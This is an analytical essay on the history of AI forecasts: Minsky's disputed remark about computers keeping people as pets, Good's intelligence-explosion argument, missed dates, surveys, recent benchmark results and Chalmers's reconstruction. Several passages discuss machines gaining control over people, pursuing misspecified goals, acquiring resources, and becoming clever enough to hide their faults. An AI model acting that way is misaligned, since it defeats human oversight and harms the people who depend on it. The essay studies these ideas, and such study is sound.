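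Minsky's public predictions before 1970 were much more optimistic than "four to four hundred years". In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". That year he also thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas with only a larger memory. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Given these statements, he could have said something rasher to a journalist.

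Still, "within a generation" allows several times as long as three to eight years, and in the passage Clarke quoted, Minsky had found it hard to say how close the threshold was. None of his signed statements supports the shorter estimate, so it is safest to treat it as Darrach's report, which Minsky disputed.

The denials that Crevier and Stork recorded concern the forecast of human-level intelligence, not the remark about pets. McCorduck wrote of "quotations" in the plural, which might include the remark, but without the rebuttal nobody can tell which sentences Minsky disowned. Muehlhauser could not find a copy and ended his study by asking whether anyone still had one.

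In his 1966 article, Minsky had already made the main points of the argument that Darrach reported. He said that programs could come to improve themselves rapidly, that machines would not stop just short of human intelligence, and that people might not keep control of them. He did not mention pets there, or claim that a machine would rise from average to genius in a few months. Minsky may well have made the joke, since it fits what he believed and no one is known to have specifically denied it, but the only evidence for it is Darrach's unreliable article. The 1966 article is the better source for Minsky's views on control.

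### How the remark changed

Later writers mostly ignored these doubts, and some made the quotation less accurate. The Wikiquote copy keeps all three sentences, from the one about computers gaining control to the one about pets, and correctly cites page 68 of *Life*, but it has no note that Minsky disputed quotations in the article.

*The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the American Heritage website, has a much more distorted version of the remark. The site dates the essay March 2025, but the text treats the animated assistant in Microsoft Word as a current example of AI, so it must date from about 2001. In this version, Minsky declared in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation, and was "cocky enough to add" that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets".

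The first half of this is a fair abridgement of what Minsky wrote in 1967. The second half keeps almost nothing of what Darrach reported. It dates the remark to 1967 instead of 1970 and adds a deadline of ten years, perhaps rounded from "three to eight". It also leaves out the condition that computers must first gain control and the mention of luck, and the loss of the latter changes the meaning of the remark. Darrach reported Minsky as hoping that machines might keep people as pets if things went well, but the essay makes him certain that they would not.

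These changes turn a warning into a boast. The author used the sentence to show how foolish the early optimists were, and a confident prediction with a date does that much better than a worry about what might follow a loss of control. The date also makes the prediction seem easy to refute, because ten years passed and computers did not take over. That shows that the date was wrong, but not what would happen if computers did gain control.

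### Wishes, and the danger of granting them

Minsky returned to the subject in 1984, in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* (the MIT copy is dated October 1). He begins by discussing how people use things they do not understand. A driver need not know how the engine works, and people do not know how their own minds work either. He says they cope by treating each strange thing as though it resembled something familiar.

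He applied this to programming. The languages of the time were useful only for describing processes, so a programmer had to tell the computer how to do something. Minsky thought people would have to invent ways of "expressing intentions" instead, so they could say what they wanted and leave the method to the machine. He thought this would bring serious risks, the first being that it is always dangerous to give up "the responsibility of understanding exactly how our wishes will be realized" (Minsky, 1984).

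For instance, somebody who writes out every step of a payroll program can check each step for harm, but somebody who only asks a machine to cut payroll costs has to hope that it won't do so by sacking staff. The more methods the machine has, the more ways it has to satisfy the request literally while defeating its purpose.

People may not know their own purposes well enough to state them. In an extract from the afterword on the website Longterm Wiki, Minsky suggests that anyone offered three wishes by a genie should use the first to ask what he most wants. He thought a slight accident of careless design could be enough to make very powerful machines put their goals ahead of people's. They might do so for benevolent reasons, and he gave the example of Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which machines protect people from themselves.

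The afterword describes the danger more precisely than *Life*, where a computer goes wrong by ranking its own efficiency above its ethical duties. In the afterword, a computer can go wrong by faithfully pursuing a badly chosen purpose that its designers would still defend. According to Longterm Wiki, Eric Drexler recalled that by 1990 at the latest, Minsky was also arguing that acquiring resources is an instrumental goal for almost any machine, and that this could bring it into conflict with people even if its final goal had nothing to do with them. Drexler published this recollection in 2015, so it is weaker evidence than the afterword.

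Minsky did not expect people to find all such faults by inspection. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he wrote that every system people build will surprise them with new kinds of flaws, until the machines become clever enough to hide their faults.

### Machines as children

Between these warnings, Minsky published a much more welcoming account of what might replace humanity. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), another article for *Scientific American*, begins with the complaint that people's health often gives out before they achieve wisdom and wealth. Minsky proposed that people would first replace worn-out body parts, then augment their brains, and eventually replace their brains entirely using nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Once free of the limits of biology, they could decide how long to live, and could choose immortality.

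He also looked forward to "mind children", artificial minds that might think a million times faster than people and so get through a year of human thought in about half a minute. Minsky answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children."

In *Life*, people and machines are separate, and one ends up at the mercy of the other. In the 1994 article, some of the machines are people who have replaced their bodies and brains, and the rest are successors that people deliberately created. This view may explain the phrase that had troubled Clarke. Parents do not usually want to control their children forever, and someone who saw intelligent machines as descendants might not want to control them forever either.

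Minsky's own 1984 afterword points to a weakness in the comparison with children. Human children inherit much of their nature from their parents and grow up among people, so they usually come to care about many of the same things. A machine would care about whatever its designers managed to build into it, and Minsky warned that a slight mistake there could be enough to make it put its goals ahead of theirs. Not everyone would choose to replace their brain, either, and those who kept their old one would have to live alongside minds a million times faster and depend on their goodwill, just as people do in the remark about pets.

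## The dates that were missed

Good, Minsky and several of their colleagues also said when they expected machines to match or surpass people. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser looked up many of the original texts, and found that later writers had often exaggerated the optimism in them. The best-known dates are these:

| Forecaster | Year | What would exist | Predicted date | Outcome |
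|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| Good | 1962 | A machine that designs its successor | 1978 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine (more likely than not) | By 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, according to Darrach | 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |
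| Other researchers, according to Darrach | 1970 | The same | 1985 | Missed |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open until 2030 |

Good's predicted date was 16 years away in 1962, but in 1970 the middle of his range was 24 years away. He got his 1959 range by multiplying and dividing a guess of 20 years by one and a half. That guess assumed that somebody would build the artificial brain within 100 years, by 2059, which he thought more likely than not.

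Simon's forecast is harder to interpret. American Heritage gives his deadline as 1985, but Muehlhauser dates the statement to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage without being better at anything. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or make two repairs in an hour, and a person can process one invoice or make one repair. The machine is better at both, but it makes sense to leave the repairs to the person, because the machine could process 50 invoices in the time it takes to make one repair. So Simon may have meant human-level AI even though he expected people to keep some jobs.

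### Why the dates were too early

In 1962 Good estimated the cost of his machine by counting neurons. The human cerebral cortex has about 10 billion, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. From this he put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought the figure might be too high, since electronic components would work about a million times as fast as neurons. He gave no calculation for the date. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites the date as an example of a forecast based simply on the forecaster's feelings, along with one of Armstrong's own.

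A neuron count suggests how much hardware a machine might need, but not how to connect it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to wire them up to simulate a brain. In 1961 Minsky had thought it just possible that an IBM 704 with more memory could match a man in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone from 2015, is 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. The phone still did not have human-level intelligence.

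Early successes with games and proofs misled people too. Good was impressed that some computer proofs were better than any their programmers would have thought of. One program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its mirror image. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intelligence.

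Most game programs worked by searching through possible moves and replies, whose number multiplies at every step. Donald Michie, a machine intelligence researcher at the University of Edinburgh, regarded this "combinatorial explosion" as the natural enemy of everyone in the field. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) illustrates it with the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard when two opposite corners are removed. A program that tries one arrangement after another will never finish if the board is large enough. But anyone who notices that the missing corners are the same colour, and that every domino covers one white and one black square, knows at once that the answer is no. Michie wrote that nobody had yet devised a program that could invent such helpful ways of representing a problem.

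Researchers also had no measure of how hard common sense is. According to Michie, everyone is a grandmaster at finding their way around and handling objects, but long practice makes these skills feel simple. He thought sending a robot to the tobacconist's would be much harder than sending a spacecraft to the Moon. A few equations provided all the information the Apollo guidance computer needed about its surroundings, while the robot might encounter a locked door, a blocked staircase or bad weather.

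Language posed the same problem. Michie borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" fear violence. Here "they" means the councilmen, but if the reason is that "they" advocate revolution, it means the women. Readers see this immediately, but only because they know a great deal about councils, protests and politics. In the 1970s, according to American Heritage, nobody could come close to making a computer understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does.

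Armstrong and Sotala add a more general explanation. Experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, but forecasters of human-level AI may wait decades to find out. People are also fairly good at predicting how long hard work ("grind") will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea ("insight"). Good treated AI largely as grind in his neuron count, since he assumed that enough components and training would produce it. Michie's examples suggest that the field also needed insights, whose timing nobody could predict.

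Some people were sceptical at the time. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, said in a 1961 lecture that computers were poor at many things people do easily. John McCarthy told him his general picture was almost completely false, and Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked whether he would live that long. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a much longer critique, which Muehlhauser thinks was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have shared the early optimism after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits this is easy to say in hindsight.

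### What 67 computer scientists expected

Most of the famous dates come from people who chose to make a prediction in public, so a 1972 poll is a better guide to what the field believed. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Michie published the results, but he may not have run the poll himself, according to *Michie Survey*, a summary by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts.

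According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent of respondents expected such computers within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median answer at 50 years, or 2022, which was further off than the median in almost all later surveys. Respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so someone who thought 35 years most likely may have chosen 50. Almost three-quarters of the answers could still have come true when Grace wrote, but now that 2022 has passed, only the 42 per cent who chose more than 50 years can still be right.

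Respondents to the poll also rated the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Minsky was therefore far from alone in worrying about control, even though most of his colleagues thought human-level machines were a long way off. Most respondents also expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to decline.

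In June of the same year, Michie, McCarthy and eight other men from universities, industry and banking met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, describes its purpose as addressing threats to humanity from machine intelligence. In his summary, Michie described a danger close to the one in Darrach's article. City dwellers might come to depend on computer networks that nobody could fully understand or control for traffic, banking and hospitals. The group's possible remedies included auditing computer programs and researching programs that could understand other programs.

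### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala wanted to know whether predictions about AI had any value. They used a database of 257 predictions, which two researchers had compiled for MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) from literature going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. For a range he used the midpoint, and where a forecaster gave a year a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. If a forecaster predicted only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

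The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. The largest group of forecasts put AI 16 to 25 years away. It included 21 of the 62 forecasts the study classed as expert (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 it classed as non-expert (39 per cent). The fifteen forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The study also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which did not support the theory.

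The best-known result of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the study's spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument. Good and several others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

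Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts had sorted the forecasters into four groups, and Armstrong then charted the forecasts again by group. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54 per cent of forecasts lay 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers, 47 per cent for futurists and 13 per cent for everyone else. The groups seem to differ, but some are tiny. The AGI researchers may also have chosen their field because they already thought success was near, so their optimism is weak evidence that specialists know more.

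The early forecasters were unusually optimistic even compared with the others in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The cleaned version of the dataset has 65 forecasts with a median of 30 years, and the six very early ones were all shorter than that. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, the probability of all six being shorter would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. AI Impacts also found that surveys tend to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting views are keener to announce them.

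The joke that human-level AI has always been twenty years away also has little truth in it. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, and the collection contains only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, which applied specialist knowledge to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Those forecasts are now at least ten years old, and the forecasters didn't all mean the same thing by human-level AI.

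### What a missed date proves

Good's central argument concerns only what would follow once people had built an ultraintelligent machine. Good's date was wrong because no such machine existed in 1978, but his argument can't be tested until someone builds one.

A missed deadline may prove little about whether a prediction will eventually come true. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after that deadline, so anyone who concluded in 1967 that computers would never play so well was wrong. The researchers who saw chess as the core of intelligence were also wrong. According to American Heritage, most people took the victory to show only that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculations.

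Long delays count against the claim that machines will reach the human level at all. Suppose that in 1960 a reader gives this an 80 per cent chance of happening within a hundred years, with every year equally likely, and a 20 per cent chance of never happening. After sixty years without success, 48 of the 80 percentage points are ruled out, leaving 32 for success and 20 for "never". The chance of success is then 32/52, or about 62 per cent, which is a moderate fall. If the reader had instead put the whole 80 per cent before 1978, the chance would now be zero.

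The missed dates most weaken the early forecasts of what would happen after machines reached the human level. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might cost only twice as much as one with ordinary human abilities, and Darrach reported that Minsky expected machines to go from average to genius in a few months. Both figures came from the same intuitions about the difficulty of intelligence that had produced the dates, not from experiments. Those intuitions had failed badly on the one stage that anybody could check, so a reader can accept the conditional argument and still put little trust in the "few months".

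The missed dates don't show that later forecasts must also be too early. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that people should be much less certain about any date, which means the machines could arrive earlier than predicted as well as later. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) also found that experts were generally overconfident. Shannon thought that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, but he warned in 1963 that technological prophecies are often far too conservative, because people extend trends in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially.

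## Why machines would not stop at the human level

Those who predicted superintelligence saw no reason to think human intelligence was a natural upper limit, so they expected a machine that reached it to surpass it. In 1966 Minsky called it unreasonable to suppose otherwise.

Even if machines could surpass humans, it doesn't follow that anyone would build ones that do. Physics allows airliners to fly faster than sound, and Concorde carried passengers at twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, but today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s because flying faster costs too much. Anyone who claims that machines will pass the human level has to show both that the limits on human brains do not apply to machines and that somebody will find it worth paying to go further.

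### What holds brains back

Good's reasons why people are not cleverer were mostly anatomical. Good cited the noise in very small neurons and the risk of a top-heavy head, and suggested in 1962 that the human body may already be about as tall as its bones can support. These limits apply to an animal that has to carry its brain around, but not to a machine that fills a building.

Energy also limits brains, though Good did not mention it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post about its test for AI systems, ARC Prize assumes that a brain runs on about 20 watts, so an hour and a half of thought uses 0.6 cents' worth of electricity. A machine's owner can supply as much power as they can afford. But brains are also much more efficient, since a single model's run through the same test cost between $17,000 and $50,000. The first human-level machine might be so expensive to run that nobody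 could enlarge it or make many copies for some time.

Neurons are also slow, and Good expected machine components to be a million times as fast. A machine built from them would not necessarily think a million times as fast, though, since it might need far more steps for each thought.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a machine could greatly surpass people. *Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only much faster. *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing intellect. *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better.

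Suppose that a system has the same abilities as a good engineer but thinks 50 times as fast. If the work is all thinking, the system would do a 40-hour week's work in 48 minutes, and 50 weeks' work in 40 hours. If 10 of the 40 hours are spent waiting for a laboratory test, the week's work would take 10 hours and 36 minutes, making the system less than four times as fast as the engineer.

Machines could also pass the human level by being copied. Training another engineer takes decades, but copying a program requires only another computer to run it on. Good thought that linked machines would have an advantage over human committees, which "have to communicate via the slow medium of speech". He expected the machines to organise themselves as a hierarchy and work out their own way of communicating. Extra copies help less when a task is hard to divide, and copies of the same system may all make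 the same mistake.

Michie's checkerboard puzzle shows why the quality of thinking is different from its speed or the number of copies running. On a large enough board, running the trial-and-error program 50 times faster, or in a thousand copies, would hardly help somebody who had not thought of looking at the colours.

Once a human-level system exists, running it faster or running more copies needs no new ideas, only more or better hardware. Machines could therefore far outperform people even if the quality of their thought could never exceed the human level. Their owners would also have an obvious reason to pay for the hardware, because the extra work would be worth money to them. This is the best answer to the example of Concorde, provided that running the system costs less than its work is worth.

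### Chess and Go

Games provide the longest record of machines passing through the human range. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A beginner rates about 800, and the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the best program of 1957 at about 800, though the evidence for this is rather poor. It finds that a program first rated above any human in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not show that it would have had the higher rating. By these dates, computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to better than any human.

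They did not slow to a halt there. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3,558, or 676 points above Carlsen's peak. Under the Elo formula, the weaker player's expected score per game is then

1 / (1 + 10^(676/400)) ≈ 0.02

or about two points from a hundred games. The figure is rough, because programs and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents. AI Impacts knows of no upper limit to how well chess can be played.

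Go programs took at least 30 years to cross the range of human skill, though many people remember the crossing as much quicker because DeepMind's AlphaGo made such a large jump at the end. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs already played better than human beginners by 1987, and AlphaGo did not beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, until May 2017. Five months after that match, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him.

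Computers have passed through the range of human ability faster at some tasks. According to AI Impacts (2020), in classifying photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, they went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years.

The two games support the claim that machines need not stop at the human level, but they count against Good's view that the step from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton is small. Computers took half a century to go from novice to champion at chess.

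Chess and Go are also unusually favourable to machines. The rules are exact, the result of a game is clear within minutes, and a program can play against itself any number of times. When Clarke predicted in Playboy in 1968 that a computer would become world champion, he added that die-hards would retort that chess "doesn't involve real thinking". That objection had some merit because the best chess programs could only play chess, so broader tests are better evidence.

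### From almost nothing to almost everything

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch released 50 exceptionally difficult ones as Tier 4 in July 2025. The best score at the time was about 5 per cent, and by September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent. The Chinese technology news outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the model soon afterwards solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and that Epoch declared the test saturated.

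The rise in scores was real, but the test conditions also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 2 per cent in July 2025, when connection errors affected 8 of the 48 private problems. In November, Epoch let models read and write ten times as much text on each problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro then scored 31 per cent on the original problems, and that Epoch had to test it by hand through the ChatGPT website. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent.

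In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). If right answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 per cent on the original set. Part of the jump from 38 to 97.6 per cent may therefore come from these changes to the test rather than from a better model.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not. If cheating explained the model's success, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. The samples are small, and the comparison does not cover Astra.

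ARC-AGI-3 requires less knowledge and more learning. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experimenting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember.

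ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets Astra keep its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. The proper comparison is with Astra's own Standard harness score of 62.7 per cent.

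Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent, 34 points above its score at maximum effort without the adapter. The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models with each other, but the adapter may be fairer for comparing a model with human players, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

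With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The humans were about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and the median for each level included only those who completed it. The result shows that Astra learned these games more efficiently than an ordinary person, but it is little evidence of how Astra would compare with the best human players. ARC Prize says that the games, unlike the world, are closed-ended and predictable, and it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

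Near-perfect scores also don't show how far a system could go, because a test can't record anything above 100 per cent. Unsolved problems have no such limit. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. No human had managed that, so the model had gone beyond human achievement on at least one problem.

That success was still a selected one. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, giving each system a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent, and the other four solved none. Since the problems were open, even two solutions went beyond what people had achieved on this list. But the result is far below 97.6 per cent, and it shows how much harder research is than an examination whose setters know the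 answers.

### Many abilities, no single ladder

The critics' most basic complaint is that there is no "human level" to pass. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which people can't do, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic far better than people. Kelly therefore thinks it makes little sense to call one mind simply "smarter" than another.

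François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, made a related argument the same year in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He held that every intelligence, including human intelligence, is specialised for a particular body and way of life, so a human brain placed in an octopus might not survive more than a few days. He also pointed out that people owe most of their abilities to language, tools and their civilisation's accumulated knowledge rather than to the brain alone.

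Both men are right that intelligence has no single natural scale, but the claim does not depend on one. If a machine is better than a person at every ability on a list, it ranks higher overall however the abilities are weighted. If it is better at most and worse at a few, the ranking depends on the weights, and it is more useful to ask which abilities matter for a particular purpose. Squirrels are better than people at gathering nuts, but this gives them little advantage over people. A machine could lack many human abilities and still be far better at science or engineering.

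Chollet's point about civilisation is harder to answer, because a lone genius with no books or instruments would discover very little, and so would a lone machine. Present AI systems, however, learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can use the same software tools as people. Still, the objection suggests that a machine's achievements will depend on its access to laboratories, equipment and other people's work as well as on its intelligence.

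### Services instead of a mind

Drexler, who had told Vinge that people could confine superhuman intelligences, later questioned whether such intelligences would be individuals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how companies make AI. Their research and development produces systems that perform tasks, such as translating a document or designing a part. Over time, services like these could cover almost every task people do, including developing further services. Agents that pursue their own goals would be one kind of product among many, and the process would not require them.

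He separates competence from the ability to learn, which people tend to conflate because human experts have both. A translation service could surpass every human translator without learning anything while it works. It could also contain a great deal of knowledge about the world and have no purpose beyond translating the next document.

Drexler objects to the image of a single artificial mind, but not to the claim that machines would surpass people. He describes the services as "superintelligent-level", and a large enough collection of them would fit Bostrom's idea of collective superintelligence. His model changes the later part of the argument, since a collection of tools has no obvious reason to resist its users. He does not call it safe, because the services could help somebody build a dangerous agent.

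Recent systems only partly fit the model. The same Astra model solved research-level mathematics and learned unfamiliar games, so it is much more general than a translation service. In another set-up, where it could run its own code, ARC Prize watched it write specialised tools as it needed them. For a maze game, it wrote one program to find the way, another to fight the guards and a third to predict their patrols.

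### An uneven profile

Machines may also surpass people in most respects long before they do so in all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC Prize's puzzle games even though it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem. The company blamed the test conditions, and allowing the model to retain its reasoning and compress long conversations tripled its score. Some apparent gaps in ability therefore come from how people set up the system, although users who do not know the right settings will still run into them.

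Newer models are not better at everything, either. In *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter about AI, Zvi found the later GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5, a rival model from Anthropic. This is one user's judgement, but a single score would not show such a trade-off.

A few weak abilities can greatly limit a machine's usefulness. Suppose that a job has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a machine completes each of the first nine 99 per cent of the time but the tenth only half the time. It completes the whole job in 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 46 per cent, of attempts. Until the machine improves at the tenth step, its owners will need a person to do or check that step.

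Unevenness can therefore delay both human-level AI and superintelligence, and Good's ultraintelligent machine could take longest because it must meet a stricter standard. But unevenness also makes machines less likely to stop at the human level. A machine counts as human-level only when its weakest important ability has caught up with an ordinary person's, and by then its strongest abilities may have been superhuman for years, as calculation and chess already are. Machines might never go through a period of being roughly as intelligent as people in every important ability.

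## From better designers to an intelligence explosion

Machines could pass the human level and then improve only as fast as human engineers improved them. Good expected an explosion because the machines would take over the engineering. His inference needs more premises than he wrote down. In full, it runs roughly like this:

1. People build a machine that surpasses every human at all intellectual work.
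2. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. Its advantage covers the design of intelligent machines in particular.
4. Each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design the next machine.
5. Each round of design takes little time.
6. Nothing else that the work requires, such as computer chips, electricity or experimental results, runs short.
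7. Machine intelligence therefore rises very fast and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good stated only the first two premises and the conclusion. His definition also covers the third, but real systems are better at some tasks than others, and one that outperformed every mathematician might still be a mediocre AI researcher. The definition doesn't support the other three premises, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. For example, a machine might design an excellent successor in an afternoon, but the chips for it might take three years to manufacture.

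### Chalmers's reconstruction

In 2010 Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. He distinguished three levels. *AI*, in his usage, is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

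1. Absent defeaters, people will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
3. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++ soon after, with the same proviso.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A *defeater* is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. The definition has to be this narrow because counting anything that prevents superintelligence as a defeater would reduce the conclusion to the trivial claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

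The generous time limits make the conclusion much weaker than Good's. Two steps of several decades each would fit Chalmers's conclusion, but few people would call that an explosion. The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be significant, because human intelligence is growing anyway through cultural development and a rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade. Chalmers replied in 2012 that three centuries at that rate would add only 90 points. That might produce people at the level of AI+, but the gain would be far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human.

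Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the result would be AI. But this doesn't support the second premise, since a more accurate simulation only copies the same mind more faithfully.

The second premise requires what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to create more intelligent systems. He notes that biological reproduction does not qualify, because having better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Programming and machine learning probably qualify, since engineers can nearly always improve a program or train it further. If the first AI were an emulated brain, Chalmers expects that it would soon help people find an extendible method, for instance by letting them run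 it on faster hardware or experiment with changes to it.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise contains Good's own argument. The first AI+, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by some amount δ. AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on, with each machine exceeding its creator's intelligence by at least δ. If every machine in the series can create the next one, the series continues by mathematical induction. After enough steps, the gains add up to AI++.

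Chalmers's argument that every machine can create the next one relies on a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, and that AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence. Then 49 generations are enough, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. But if the first gain is 10 per cent, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point, however many machines are built.

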